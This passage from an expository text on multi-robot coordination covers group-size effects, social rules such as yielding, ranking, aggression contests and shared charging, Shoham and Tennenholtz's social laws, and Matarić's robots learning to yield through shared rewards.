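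Kuckling and colleagues suggest that a system tuned to its best size may work well for a long time and then break down. This is speculation, since they have no data from a working warehouse, but it is a reason to run a group with somewhat fewer agents than the number that maximizes output. In the simple model, eight agents produce 5.2 units and ten produce 5.5, so the last two add only 0.3 even if nothing goes wrong.

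### When output per agent rises

With synergy, twice as many agents would finish a task in less than half the time. Hamann writes in *Superlinear Scalability in Parallel Computing and Multi-robot Systems* that this more-than-proportional speed-up sometimes happens in parallel computing and more often with groups of robots. But the measured speed-up depends as much on the single agent used for comparison as on the group.

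Suppose a prize is in box 51 of 100. An agent that starts at box 1 opens 51 boxes to find it. If a second agent starts at box 51, the pair finds it immediately, 51 times as fast as the first agent alone. But the pair is only twice as fast as a single agent that alternates between the two halves of the row, because that agent finds the prize in the second box it opens. An article in the programming magazine Dr. Dobb's gives two main ways to get speed-ups like the 51-fold one in computing. A program can do disproportionately less work, or it can use disproportionately more resources, such as the extra fast memory that comes with each added processor.

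Rules for working in a group can also handicap an agent working alone. In the trials by Rosenfeld and colleagues, one method made robots assume they were stuck if they hadn't moved much for a while. A lone robot using this method sometimes assumed it was stuck when it was only slowing down to pick up a puck. It collected 8.7 pucks, about two fewer than other lone robots. If three robots using the method had collected 30 pucks together, their average of 10 would have suggested that working in a group helped, even though other robots collected more than that alone.

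Some tasks can't be done alone. In experiments by Auke Ijspeert and colleagues, which Lerman and colleagues describe, robots had to pull long sticks out of holes. One robot could lift a stick only halfway, and then had to hold it until another came to pull it out. Since one robot alone has zero output, any success by two is an infinite improvement. A fairer test is whether output per robot keeps rising once there are enough robots to do the task.

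Output can grow faster than the number of agents for a while, because pairs form more easily in a crowd. Hamann and colleagues calculate the chance of finding enough robots close together in a block of nine grid cells. If each cell has a 5% chance of containing a robot, the chance of finding at least two is about 7%. At 10%, it is about 23%, so doubling the density roughly triples the chance that robots can cooperate. This benefit applies only to tasks that need a partner.

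The waiting time also has to suit the size of the group. If each robot holds its stick until help arrives, three robots with four sticks will eventually all be waiting, while five robots will always have one free. Comparing the two groups this way exaggerates the benefit of the extra robots, because the three would have pulled out some sticks if they had given up after a while and looked for other sticks. A fair comparison would use the best waiting time for each group.

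Foraging is a better test because one robot can do it alone. In another version of Sugawara's experiments, robots that found a puck signalled to others for a set time before taking it home. For most signalling times, the time needed to finish was proportional to the number of robots raised to a power between −1 and −2, so it fell faster than in inverse proportion to the number of robots. With an exponent of −1.5, twice as many robots would need about 35% of the time. The pattern appeared both in simulations and with physical robots.

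A lone robot that follows the same program stops to signal when nobody is there to respond. The fair comparison is with a lone robot that takes each puck straight home. The speed-up also appeared when the pucks were spread evenly, where knowing about one puck should be less useful for finding the next. So the exponent shows that signalling robots do better in larger groups, but not that each does better than a silent robot would alone.

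The choice of measure can also create an apparent gain. *Visual Swarm Navigation via Deep Reinforcement Learning and Evolutionary Hybrid Design* (2026) tested groups of 2, 4, 8 and 16 robots. From two robots to four, the total reward slightly more than doubled, from 2,977 to 6,134. But the number of sectors explored rose only from 18.2 to 22.5, presumably because the robots covered much of the same ground. The controller was trained with four robots, so the pair was working under unfamiliar conditions. There was also no result for one robot.

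Weaver ants provide the fairest comparison. They pull leaves together to build nests, and a lone ant can pull too. According to the press report *Weaver ants could inspire robots that work like a dream team*, Madelyne Stewardson of Macquarie University and her colleagues found in 2025 that each ant's pulling force almost doubled as teams grew. The task and the measure were the same for every team size, so this is synergy in the strict sense. The ants gained by pulling on the same thing in the same direction, whereas foraging robots mostly work apart and meet when they need the same space. The robots have no such advantage unless they share something useful, such as the location of the pucks.

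## The social rules agents can follow, and what each costs

A social rule can reduce the time robots lose when they get in each other's way, either by shortening each meeting, as yielding and right of way do, or by making meetings rarer, as separate territories do. Every rule also requires something, such as waiting, signalling or extra equipment, and a rule that prevents collisions can still slow the group down.

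### Yielding

To yield, a robot needs only a sensor that can tell robots from other objects. It loses some time by yielding, and the rule can fail if both robots yield in the same way, because they may then meet again in the same place.

How far a robot should back off depends on the size of the group. *A Study of Marginal Performance Properties in Robotic Teams*, by Rosenfeld, Kaminka and Kraus, describes several ways of yielding in simulated foraging. Some robots steered away from each other in a slightly randomized direction. They lost little time per meeting, and in groups of up to seven they came closest to the output of robots that could drive through each other, but their losses rose steeply in larger groups. Other robots backed away for 100 simulation steps. They lost more time in small groups but did better in large ones, because their losses rose only in proportion to group size.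 Presumably a robot that moves only slightly aside in a crowd soon has to move aside again.

A robot can also wait until it is stuck before it yields. In one group, robots that had hardly moved for 100 steps wandered at random for the next 150. A shorter wait would have made robots wander more often when they weren't stuck, and a longer one would have let jams last too long, so Rosenfeld and colleagues tried different values until they found one that worked.

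### Fixed right of way and taking turns

A fixed right-of-way rule settles in advance which robot yields. Examples are keeping right, and giving way to the robot on the right or to the one with the higher rank. The robots don't have to negotiate, but both must be able to perceive the difference that decides who goes first.

Some of these rules can cause deadlock. If four robots reach a crossing together and each gives way to the one on its right, nobody moves. A ranking avoids this because one robot always outranks the rest, but the lowest-ranked robot does most of the waiting.

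A ranking can keep the lower-ranked agent from making any progress. Mitra and Shell, in *Cost, Precision, and Task Structure in Aggression-based Arbitration for Minimalist Robot Cooperation*, simulated two robots that repeatedly drove round separate routes joined by a 30-metre passage, which only one could use at a time. When the higher-ranked robot's route was short, it returned to the passage so often that the other never got through in 20,000 seconds (about five and a half hours), while the higher-ranked robot finished more than 15 laps. When both routes were 145 metres long, the robots met less often and finished almost the same number of laps.

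Taking turns yielding would share the burden, but the robots would have to recognise each other and remember who yielded last time. Zuluaga (2005) points out in *Rage Amongst the Machines* that this doesn't help much if a robot is unlikely to meet the same opponent again.

Robots can instead take turns, each moving only in its own time slot. This needs no memory of past meetings, but it multiplies the duration of a trip by roughly the number of robots, as Shoham and Tennenholtz (1995) calculate in *On social laws for artificial agent societies*. With ten robots, a one-minute trip takes about ten minutes, even if no other robot is near the route.

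### Territories and chains

If each robot keeps to its own territory, it meets others only at the borders. But a robot with nothing to do can't help in a busy area. Territories are also impractical if every robot has to use the same corridor.

Foraging robots with separate territories have to pass pucks from one area to the next, forming a bucket brigade. Robots can also form one without fixed territories. In the version Rosenfeld and colleagues tested, a robot carrying a puck dropped it when a teammate came within two robot radii, backed away for 25 steps and started searching again. The teammate was supposed to pick up the puck and take it closer to home, but often didn't.

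In groups of more than 20 robots, the bucket brigade still worked better than no rule. Its robots collected an average of over five more pucks than robots with no way to resolve a blockage, and each spent about 400 fewer steps dealing with other robots, not counting failed handovers.

### Pack and caste controllers on real robots

In *Robust Behavior-Based Control for Distributed Multi-Robot Collection Tasks*, Goldberg and Matarić compared a right-of-way rule and a territorial rule with no special rule. Four robots collected metal pucks in an enclosure of about 3.4 by 4.3 metres and delivered them to a home area in one corner. Each controller had five trials, and each trial ended when the robots had delivered 14 of the 27 pucks.

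With the *homogeneous* controller, all four robots searched and delivered independently and avoided whatever was in their way. Most collisions occurred near home, where several robots tried to deliver at once.

With the *pack* controller, all the robots could search, but only one at a time could deliver. A robot that had found a puck stopped and monitored the radio for about six seconds. If no other robot was delivering, it broadcast a request to deliver, waited about ten more seconds, and went ahead unless a higher-ranked robot had made the same request.

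With the *caste* controller, three robots searched for pucks and dropped them at a line near home. The fourth stayed near home, swept up the pucks and took them into the corner.

| Controller | Time to finish | Collisions | Collisions per minute | Distance driven by all robots |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Homogeneous | 549 seconds | 16.4 | 1.8 | 145 metres |
| Pack | 1,081 seconds | 12.6 | 0.7 | 190 metres |
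| Caste | 1,447 seconds | 20.0 | 0.8 | 374 metres |

Both rules reduced collisions near home, as intended, but made the group much slower. The pack had 23% fewer collisions than the homogeneous group but took almost twice as long. Its robots stood still for at least 16 seconds before each delivery, even if no other robot was trying to deliver. That wait was long relative to the homogeneous group's rate of one puck every 39 seconds.

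The caste group had the most collisions in total, but its rate per minute was less than half the homogeneous group's. A slow group can have a low collision rate because its collisions are spread over more time, so the rate is a poor measure of how well a rule works.

Goldberg and Matarić recommend the homogeneous controller when time or energy is short, and the pack controller when collisions could damage the robots. They found no use for the caste controller. These recommendations apply to four robots in one small enclosure, and Goldberg and Matarić point out that putting home in the middle would also change the results.

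The pack also coped well with breakdowns. At least once per trial, a robot failed while delivering. The others treated a long radio silence as a breakdown and stopped waiting. If the radio had failed completely, every robot would have treated the others as broken down, and the pack would have behaved like the homogeneous group.

A robot that stays near home can help a larger team. Indratmo and Hannawati, in *A Tool for Mobile Robotics Research*, simulated teams of up to eight robots with different densities of pucks. Teams of up to four always did better without a robot that stayed near home, which fits the result with real robots. Larger teams did better with one when there were many pucks, because so many robots were coming home at once.

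The specialist also made results more predictable. At the highest puck density, eight robots without a specialist delivered 33 pucks in their best run and only nine in their worst. But a team with a specialist could deliver only as many pucks as that one robot could carry over the last stretch.

### Choosing a winner by aggression

Many animals settle conflicts with threatening displays, which are safer than fighting. Richard Vaughan and colleagues adapted this idea for robots in 2000, and Zuluaga, who worked in Vaughan's laboratory, extended it.

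When two robots meet, each chooses an aggression level. The higher the level, the closer it lets the other robot come. Both robots back away, but the more aggressive one accepts a smaller gap, so it sooner drives forward again and pushes the other back until there is room to pass. The robots need no radio or identity numbers, because they can read each other's aggression from their movements.

Vaughan's team tried three ways of setting the level: at random, by a fixed ranking, and by how much free space the robot could see. All three performed about equally well. The contest seemed to help by making one robot give way, and it didn't seem to matter which.

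In a long passage, it can matter which robot backs out. Suppose two robots meet in a passage 10 metres long, when one has driven 8 metres into it and the other 2. If the first backs out, it wastes 16 metres, 8 in reverse and 8 returning to the same point. The second would waste only 4. Choosing at random which robot backs out wastes 10 metres on average, wherever they meet. If meetings are equally likely at every point, a fixed ranking also wastes 10 metres on average, because a robot's rank is unrelated to how far in it is, while always sending back the robot that has driven the shorter distance wastes only 5 on average.

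Zuluaga tested two rules that based a robot's aggression on the work it had already invested. Under *global investment*, aggression rose with the time spent on the current trip. Under *local investment*, it rose with the time spent in the narrow section. Six simulated robots carried loads between two rooms in a copy of a real office and in a larger building with longer narrow corridors. The table gives the average number of loads delivered.

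| Trials | No contest | Random | Global investment | Local investment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Office, first series | 28.0 | 87.3 | 79.5 | not tested |
| Long corridors, first series | 25.1 | 65.5 | 112.9 | not tested |
| Office, second series | not tested | 65.5 | 63.6 | 75.3 |
| Long corridors, second series | not tested | 64.2 | about 90 | about 90 |

Only numbers in the same row are comparable, because the length of the trials varied and the second series ran on a different computer.

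In the office, global investment was no better than choosing at random, and in the first series it was worse. The office's narrow corridor was about halfway between the rooms, so robots that met there had usually been travelling for similar times. This gave them similar aggression levels, which made their contests long. Robots using local investment delivered 15% more than robots choosing at random in the office, and about 40% more in the building with long corridors.

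A robot's past effort helps to predict its future effort, because the distance it has driven into a passage is also the distance it would have to reverse. Past effort is therefore useful here, although economists usually advise people to ignore costs they can't recover. Zuluaga attributes the advantage of local investment to its being the better predictor of future effort.

The threefold gain is measured against a weak baseline. The robots that had no contest responded to a blockage with a slow routine of random turns and movements, so a simple yielding rule might have achieved much of the same gain.

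With ten aggression levels 40 centimetres apart, the robots need over 4 metres of space for the contest to show which is more aggressive. For a test with two real robots on a small loop, Zuluaga replaced the retreat with a "staring contest", in which both robots stopped and the less aggressive one gave up waiting first. Local investment also beat random choice in this test, but each rule had only three trials.

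### The cost of signalling

A contest is worth holding only if choosing the right winner saves more time than the contest takes. Mitra and Shell tested this with two real robots that had few sensors and signalled by bumping into each other. After each bump, both robots backed off and drove forward again. The robot that had come further into the passage backed off less, so it gradually pushed the other out.

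Robots that met near the middle backed off by similar distances and kept bumping into each other, and sometimes the wrong one won because of chance variations in how they moved. But the choice of winner matters least near the middle. In the 10-metre passage, choosing correctly saves 12 metres of travel if the robots meet 2 metres from one end, and nothing if they meet halfway.

When Mitra and Shell lengthened the passage, aggression did worse and a fixed ranking became the better rule. Zuluaga, however, found that longer corridors favoured contests based on investment. The difference may come from the signals, since Zuluaga's robots could judge distances with lasers and did not have to bump into each other repeatedly.

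Mitra and Shell also found a way to shorten the contests. A robot can check after the first exchange whether it has lost ground, and retreat at once if it has. This early decision agreed with the result of the full contest about 90% of the time.

A ranking requires no signalling, and it works well if the higher-ranked robot usually has further to retreat. For example, if the same robot is always about to leave the passage when the two meet, it should have the higher rank. But to choose the ranking this way, the designer has to know where the robots will meet, which depends on the length of both routes.

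### Sharing a charging station

A robot that yields in a corridor loses a few seconds, but one that yields at a charging station keeps using its battery and stops working if it waits too long. So a rule for sharing energy has to limit how long any robot waits. A strict ranking could leave the lowest-ranked robot with a flat battery.

In *Sharing a Charging Station in Collective Robotics*, Muñoz, Sempé and Drogoul studied three real robots that shared one station. They considered ranking the robots or having them negotiate, but tested only competition, in which the first robot to reach the station used it. They thought negotiation would probably work best but was beyond the robots of the time.

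Each minute of charging gave a robot about five minutes of work, so one robot needed the station for a sixth of the time and three needed it for half the time. Six could have shared it only if they had arrived in perfect sequence and connected instantly, but connecting took 20 to 30 seconds. With more than six, no rule could have kept them all working full time.

There was enough charging time for three robots, but they could still block each other's access. Robots designed to look after their own batteries would keep trying to reach the station, surrounding it so that no robot could get in or out. Muñoz and colleagues therefore added a rule for giving up. If a robot couldn't see the station after a quick look, it wandered away for at least 15 seconds before trying again.

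This worked for an hour when the robots started with 5, 10 and 15 minutes of charge, because they needed the station at different times. Delays were still long. The robots started looking for the station with 7.5 minutes of charge left, but some had only about 2 minutes left when they connected.

Robots that start with equal charge all need the station at once. If each goes to recharge with 4 minutes left and each recharge takes more than 2 minutes, the third robot has to wait more than 4 minutes, so its battery runs out before its turn.

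Muñoz and colleagues solved this by having robots charge whenever they happened to see the station, if they had less than 10 minutes of charge left. In an hour-long run, all 19 attempts to connect succeeded. The robots began taking turns, although no rule required it and they had no information about each other's charge. But they recharged so early that they worked for only 7.2 minutes at a time on average. When they followed this rule for the first two cycles and then returned to the original one, they kept taking turns and worked for more than 10 minutes at a time. The combined rule was tested in only two runs, so the evidence is limited.

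Later systems rely more on communication. *Multi-robot energy autonomy with wind and constrained resources* (Fouad and Beltrame, 2021) presents a control method for robots that share a station, and assumes that every robot can communicate with every other. Robohub's *robot teams create supply chain to deliver energy to explorer robots* describes robots that negotiate, as in a market, over which of them may recharge. Another approach is to make the station less scarce. In *Towards Long-Term Collective Experiments*, Vaussard, Rétornaz and colleagues built a station that swaps a robot's battery, so the robot doesn't have to stand still while it charges.

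### Social laws fixed in advance

Shoham and Tennenholtz asked how a designer could choose rules for robots that different people would program. A single programmer can't plan for every robot if others keep adding new ones, and robots that negotiate every time they meet may do little else. Shoham and Tennenholtz proposed *social laws*, restrictions that every robot obeys and every programmer can rely on. For example, if all robots keep right, no two meet head-on.

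A law can be safe and still be too strict. Shoham and Tennenholtz imagined robots on a square grid, where robots collide if they are on the same square. Their first law makes all robots move constantly along one winding route through every square. The robots never collide, and they don't need sensors. But on a grid of 100 by 100 squares, a robot might have to visit almost 10,000 squares to reach a square next to it.

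Another of their laws sets up a network of one-way streets on the grid. At junctions, the first robot to arrive goes first, and if two arrive together, the one moving along a column has priority. Special rules apply in the blocks between streets, and each robot needs to detect only robots one square away. On a large grid *n* squares wide, a trip that would take *t* steps alone takes at most about *t* + 2*n* steps, so a trip as long as the grid is wide can take about three times as long. The guarantee requires plenty of space, because the number of robots can grow no faster than the square root of the grid's width.

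The best law also depends on how quickly the robots accelerate. Much of the delay under the one-way law comes from a long compulsory wait inside the blocks, which saves energy by reducing stops and starts. If starting from rest takes only 1.5 times as long as an ordinary step, the designer can drop this wait, and a trip takes only about 1.5 times as long as it would for a robot alone. Shoham and Tennenholtz suggest that quick acceleration may be worth more than a sophisticated communication system.

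They also define a social law more generally, as a set of prohibitions that each forbid an action in certain states. The designer lists the *focal states*, the ones agents may need to get from or to. A law is *useful* if an agent in any focal state has a legal plan for reaching any other, whatever the other agents do within the law. The law must therefore forbid enough to keep other agents from ruining the plan, while still allowing the actions the plan needs.

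No law can guarantee that two robots both reach their goals if they want the same puck in different corners, so useful laws mainly help with resource competition.

Shoham and Tennenholtz proved that finding a useful law is NP-complete in general. This means a computer can check a proposed law fairly quickly, but nobody knows a method that finds a useful one quickly in every case. With ten states and four actions, there are 40 possible prohibitions and 2^40, or about a trillion, ways to combine them. The designer can't consider the prohibitions one at a time, because a prohibition that protects one agent's plan may block another's.

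The result is less discouraging than it sounds because it concerns the hardest cases, and the designer has to find the law only once. Shoham and Tennenholtz identify conditions under which the problem becomes much easier, and people can see that keeping right is useful without simulating every route.

Getting agents to obey the rules is a more serious problem. Tennenholtz (1998) notes that the theory assumes obedience, although agents with different designers might find some laws irrational to follow. A robot benefits from keeping right if the others do too, but it may not benefit from leaving a charging station early for another robot's sake.

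### What a designer cannot foresee

The designer of a law also assumes that the system will stay the same. In *Minimal Social Laws*, Fitoussi and Tennenholtz (1998) look for useful laws with as few restrictions as possible, so that an agent whose abilities or goals change has more freedom to adapt without interfering with others. But the law must still be useful, and a designer can establish that only for the conditions they have considered.

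Small changes can affect which rule works best. Mitra and Shell found that slightly changing the relative length of two robots' routes could greatly change how often they met and how long their contests lasted. The designer of a delivery system may not know these lengths, since they depend on where people send the robots each day. Robots also break down, and the number of pucks falls as the robots collect them, so a specialist near home may be useful at the start of a task but no longer worth using by the end.

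Goldberg and Matarić responded to such uncertainty by making their controllers easy to modify and testing them on the robots, since they assumed that no sufficiently accurate model or simulation would be available. But someone has to run new trials whenever conditions change. Robots that learn can do some of this testing while they work, provided that their rewards include a signal for when yielding has helped the group.

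## How Matarić's robots learned to yield and share

Matarić's foraging robots of 1994 learned when to search, go home, rest and move away from each other, but they could not choose to stop and let another robot pass. In a later experiment, four robots learned to yield and to announce where the pucks were. The main difference was that each robot also received a reward when a robot nearby succeeded.

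### What the 1994 robots learned

Each robot had wheels, a gripper, bump and infrared sensors, and a radio that it used to determine roughly where it was and whether another robot was near. Matarić built in the reflexes for grasping a puck, dropping it at home and avoiding obstacles, partly because a robot that learned to avoid obstacles by trial and error could damage itself. The robot had to learn when to use four other behaviours: wandering in search of pucks, heading home, resting and dispersing.

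Each robot kept a table with a value for each of its four behaviours in each of 16 possible situations. All 64 values started equal. When its situation changed, the robot added the reward it had just received to the value of the behaviour it had been using in the old situation. It then picked a behaviour it had not yet tried in the new situation or, if it had tried all four, the one with the highest value.

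The robot earned rewards for grasping a puck, dropping it at home and waking up at home after the "night". It received penalties for dropping a puck or waking up anywhere else. These events could be far apart, so Matarić added two *progress estimators*, which gave rewards while a behaviour was still under way. When carrying a puck, the robot was rewarded for getting closer to home and penalised for moving away from it. When another robot was close by, it was rewarded for increasing the distance between them and penalised for failing to. If a behaviour made no progress for a set time, the robot switched to another.

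The estimators also made lucky successes less misleading. Suppose a robot carrying a puck swerves around an obstacle and happens to end up at home. It gets the delivery reward while wandering, so it overvalues wandering. But if it also gets a small reward whenever it moves closer to home, the steady rewards for homing soon outweigh the accidental one.

Matarić compared three reward schemes, with 20 trials of 15 minutes for each. In the first, a robot earned a reward only for delivering a puck, and it used Q-learning, a standard method that takes expected later rewards into account. If a Q-learner takes action *a* in situation *x*, receives reward *r* and ends up in situation *y*, it updates the value of that action:

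*Q*(*x*, *a*) ← *Q*(*x*, *a*) + *β*(*r* + *γV*(*y*) − *Q*(*x*, *a*)).

Here *V*(*y*) is the highest value of any action in the new situation, *γ* sets how much later rewards count, and *β* sets how far a single experience shifts the value. When steps usually occur in the same order, a reward for the last step gradually raises the value of the earlier ones. Matarić's robots did not follow a regular sequence, because what a robot did next depended on which other robots it ran into.

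The Q-learners learned at most a third of the correct policy. Robots that summed the rewards for all the events learned at least half, and robots that also had the progress estimators learned at least two thirds. The Q-learners used a different algorithm as well as different rewards, so only the comparison between the other two groups isolates the effect of better rewards. The scores measure agreement with a policy that Matarić worked out by hand, not the number of pucks the robots brought home.

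Her thesis includes the final table of one robot that used the third scheme, and it shows how other robots complicated the learning. The robot's top choice matched the correct policy in 15 of the 16 situations. In the sixteenth, when the robot was away from home in the daytime, carrying a puck and near another robot, it scored wandering at 100 and heading home at 95. The best behaviour led the second-best by an average of about 49 points in the eight situations without a neighbour, but by only about 26 in the eight with one. Any movement away from a neighbour earned a reward, so several behaviours looked almost equally good.

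Adding robots slowed learning under all three schemes, most of all for the Q-learners. The delay was most noticeable when a robot had no puck, a situation the homing estimator did not cover. Matarić gives no figures for the slowdown, so we can't tell how large it was.

Learning is difficult partly because each robot's surroundings include other robots that are still changing their behaviour. A robot may learn to drive straight home while the others happen to be elsewhere, but this may stop working once they learn to do the same.

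### Why selfish robots don't learn to yield

Matarić's 1994 robots learned to move apart, but not to yield. If two robots carrying pucks meet near home, both earn a reward for backing off, and both may then turn towards home and meet again in the same place. Matarić considered adding a yielding behaviour that would let only one robot move at a time in a crowd. A similar rule had made little difference when robots only had to gather or spread out, but she expected it to help more in foraging, where robots travel between fixed places.

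Adding the option to stop would not have been enough, because of how the robots assigned credit for rewards. Suppose robots A and B meet near home, each with a puck. A stops, and B drives in, drops its puck, and receives a reward, which raises the value B gives to going ahead. A receives nothing while it stands still. It delivers its own puck a little later, but by then it is heading home with no robot in its way, so the reward raises the value of heading home in that situation and leaves the value of stopping for another robot unchanged.

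Suppose, for example, that a robot that goes ahead gets through in one meeting out of four and earns one point each time it does. After 100 attempts at each behaviour, it has earned 25 points from going ahead and none from stopping, even if stopping let the other robot through 90 times.

A selfish learner can sometimes learn to yield. In the corridor game, a robot facing another that always goes loses 4 seconds by yielding and 20 by going. If it measured its own delay after every meeting, and the other robot behaved consistently, it could learn to yield just to save itself time. But Matarić's robots earned rewards for events such as deliveries, not for saving a few seconds, and the robots they met did not behave consistently.

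Learning to announce pucks is even harder. A robot benefits from other robots' announcements whether or not it announces its own finds. If the pile is small, announcing it may also leave the robot fewer pucks to collect on later trips.

### How the shared reward worked

In the later experiment, Matarić (1997) gave four robots the skills to forage and had them learn only how to behave towards each other. Each robot tracked six yes-or-no conditions: whether it was at home, near pucks, near another robot, *too* near another robot, or carrying a puck, and whether it had received a message. It could stop, send a message, continue what it was doing, or go to where the latest message came from.

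Six conditions allow up to 64 situations, and with four behaviours that makes as many as 256 values to learn, four times as many as in 1994. (The true number is somewhat smaller, since a robot can't be too near another without being near it.)

The robots could not sense what other robots were doing, so Matarić had each one broadcast its current behaviour and any reward it was receiving, over roughly its sensing range. A robot could then gain by succeeding at something itself, copying what a neighbour was doing, or receiving a share of a neighbour's reward. Psychologists call learning from rewards that others receive *vicarious reinforcement*, but in Matarić's system the robot that shares in the reward gets actual points.

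A and B again meet near home with their pucks. A stops and B proceeds. B drops its puck at home, receives a reward, and raises the value of proceeding, as a selfish robot would. But B also broadcasts the reward. A is still nearby, so it receives the reward too and raises the value of stopping when too near another robot. A third robot, C, may be close enough to detect that A stopped and that a reward followed. C then has a reason to try stopping the next time it gets too near another robot.

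The reward is the same for A and B, so neither gains by going first. This makes their meeting a game of pure coordination, as in the corridor when both robots are rewarded for a short total delay. But here nobody has to calculate the total delay, because each reward goes to whichever robots are near.

A can connect B's reward to its own stop only if the reward arrives while A is still stopped and in range. Near home, the reward arrives within a few seconds. If the robots met halfway across a large building, B might be far out of range by the time it delivered its puck, and A would be doing something else.

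The robots learned to announce pucks in the same way. Suppose D finds a pile and sends a message. E follows the message, finds the pucks, receives a reward and broadcasts that reward. E then raises the value it gives to following messages, and D raises the value it gives to sending one when it is near pucks. Distance is less of a problem here because following the message brings E to the place D sent it from, although D must still be there.

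But sending a message helps only if another robot follows it, so robots that start out doing neither could take a long time to discover that the two work together. Matarić's rule for choosing behaviours helped. A robot chose the behaviour with the highest value 60% of the time and a random one 10% of the time. The other 30% of the time, it followed the most recent message, regardless of the value it had learned for doing so.

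If the random choices were spread evenly over the four behaviours, a robot that had not yet learned to follow messages would have followed one 2.5% of the time by chance. The extra 30% raised this to 32.5%. If three robots receive a message, the chance that at least one follows it at its next choice is then about 69%, compared with about 7% without the extra 30%. Following was therefore partly built in, but the robots still had to learn that it was worthwhile.

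Matarić also knew beforehand which rules she wanted the robots to learn. She gave them the behaviours those rules require. The robots learned when to use these behaviours, but they did not invent yielding or a language for describing where pucks were.

### How well it worked

Matarić reports that all four robots learned to yield and to share the location of pucks in over 90% of trials, after 20 to 25 minutes on average. When far from each other, they foraged separately. Groups collected a fixed number of pucks faster with the social rules, but her paper doesn't give the size of the improvement.

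The claim that the robots collected pucks twice as fast comes from Zimmer (1995), the *Discover* article, which also gives a shorter learning time of 15 minutes. The article appeared two years before the paper and may describe earlier trials. It doesn't report the number of trials or how much the results varied, so the doubling is best treated as a rough figure.

Neither account separates the effect of yielding from the effect of announcing pucks. Yielding alone would reduce the time robots spend in jams. Announcing alone would reduce the time they spend searching, but it could make jams worse by sending several robots to the same pile. Testing one group with only the yielding rule and another with only the announcing rule would have shown how much each rule contributed and whether they worked better together.

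The experiment also didn't compare the learning robots with robots programmed to follow the same rules from the start, which would have needed no training. Twenty minutes of learning is worthwhile if the designer doesn't know when yielding will help, or if conditions keep changing, but the experiment had one arena and one intended policy. It shows that robots can learn these rules from shared rewards, but not whether they can find a better rule than a designer would.

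Crowding helped this time, though it had slowed most of the learning in 1994. Matarić writes that the robots met often in the confined space and so had many chances to practise, as they probably had with dispersion. A designer might therefore train robots somewhere more crowded than the place where they will work, although nobody tested this with Matarić's robots.

### What else the robots could have shared

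Agents can share more than rewards. In *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (1993), Ming Tan studied simulated hunters that used Q-learning to chase randomly moving prey on a small grid. The hunters received a reward for a capture and a small penalty for each move without one. Each could see prey only within a limited distance. Tan compared hunters that learned independently with hunters that shared what they saw, what they had experienced, or what they had learned.

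Agents benefited from sharing what they saw if they could see far enough. A hunter caught prey in fewer steps when a scout, which couldn't capture prey itself, reported the prey it saw. The benefit grew with the scout's range of vision. Two hunters that scouted for each other also did better than independent hunters if both could see far, but with the shortest range of vision, sharing made their training worse. A short-sighted hunter tended to lose sight of the prey before its partner could learn to catch up, so its reports weren't much use.

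Hunters shared experience by sending each other episodes, which recorded everything a hunter saw and did on the way to a capture and the rewards it received. The other hunter replayed the episode as if it were its own, and so got twice as much practice. Hunters could also share a policy, either by using a single one or by averaging their separate ones every 10, 50 or 200 steps. All these methods made learning faster, but the hunters ended up no better than independent hunters that had trained for longer. Learning from an expert worked best early on, but Tan otherwise found no conclusive evidence that one method was better than another.

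The methods differ in how much the hunters have to send. To average policies, each hunter has to send its whole table to every other hunter. If Matarić's robots had done this, each would have sent up to 256 values at a time, instead of a behaviour and a reward.

Tan also tested a task that required two hunters. Independent hunters did badly because they ignored each other and often chased different prey. Hunters that could sense their partner learned more slowly at first, since they had many more situations to learn about, but ended up much better than the independent hunters. Hunters that also shared what they saw were the slowest at first but performed best in the end. So for this task, unlike the single-hunter tasks, cooperation improved the final result as well as the speed of learning. However, the number of situations can grow exponentially with the number of partners a hunter tracks,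 much as it does for Matarić's central planner.

Tan's hunters didn't have to learn to yield, because more than one could occupy the same square and they never blocked each other. Robohub's *noisy imitation speeds up group learning* describes a later experiment by Mehmet Erbas with a similar limitation. He combined imitation with individual reinforcement learning in two small robots, but each robot had its own compartment.

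Sharing episodes would probably not have taught Matarić's robots to yield either. If B had sent A a record of its trip home, A would have replayed it and learned that going ahead earns a reward. Both robots would then have learned to go ahead, and sooner. B's reward taught A to stop because A applied it to its own behaviour, which was stopping while B went ahead. Shared experience helps agents that should all do the same thing, but a shared reward can also help agents that need to do different things at the same moment.

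Tan closes with a list of open questions, including what would happen if hunters shared their intentions so they could avoid collisions, or shared their rewards.

### What the method depends on

Sharing rewards doesn't determine which robot should yield. If robots A and B have learned the same policy and are in the same situation, both may stop. If a standoff is as bad as a jam, the best they can do without different roles is for each to go with probability one half. They then choose different actions half the time, so it takes two tries on average for one to get through.

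Matarić relied on noise to break such ties. No two robots sense or move exactly alike, so one would eventually go first. Zimmer describes robots that lunged for the same puck and then kept deferring to each other before they learned to yield. The rule for choosing behaviours probably also helped, since even a robot that rated stopping highest did something else almost 40% of the time. More precise robots, or simulated ones with no randomness, could wait for each other indefinitely. They would need a right-of-way rule or deliberate randomness.

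The method also assumes that what earns one robot a reward would earn its neighbour one too. Matarić argues that this usually holds for robots at nearly the same place at the same time. But if B is carrying a puck and C isn't, heading home earns B a reward, while C would gain nothing by copying it. The assumption would fail more often for robots with different equipment or jobs.

The assumption is false for robots with conflicting goals, such as the two that want the same puck in different corners. Sharing rewards would teach each robot to help its opponent.

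Matarić programmed the broadcasts herself, and no robot could change what it sent. The system coped well with accidental errors, since the robots repeated each message a fixed number of times, ignored most corrupted messages, and only learned more slowly if one was lost. But they could not have recognised a deliberately false message, because it would look like any other. A robot that announced a large reward whenever its neighbours stopped would train them to keep stopping for it. A robot could also free-ride without lying. If its designer left out the shared rewards, it would learn to keep going while the others learned to let it through.

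Even honest broadcasts reward robots that did nothing to help. When B delivers its puck, C receives the same reward as A if it is in range, although C may have been wandering well out of B's way. This matters little when it is rare, because stopping for B leads to a delivery more often than wandering past does, but it happens more often in a crowd.

Suppose each robot delivers a puck every two minutes and A stops for ten seconds. If two uninvolved robots are in range, A receives an unrelated reward on about one stop in six. If twelve are in range, it receives about one on every stop, as many as it gets from the robot it let through. A *difference reward*, which rewards an agent only for what the group would have lost without its contribution, is meant to remove these unrelated rewards.

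This also limits Matarić's claim that the method scales well because robots communicate only with their neighbours. The claim is reasonable if a larger group has a larger space, since each robot then has about as many neighbours as before. If the extra robots share the same space, each robot has more neighbours and receives more unearned reward as the group grows. Matarić tested only four robots, so no robot had more than three neighbours.

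## Rewards that make stepping aside worth learning

If a robot is rewarded only for its own deliveries, the reward leaves out the delay that the robot causes others. A reward for the whole group's result includes that delay, but it also includes everything else the other robots do, and one robot's choice hardly changes the total. Researchers have therefore looked for rewards that depend almost entirely on a robot's own effect on the group.

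### Ten robots and two routes

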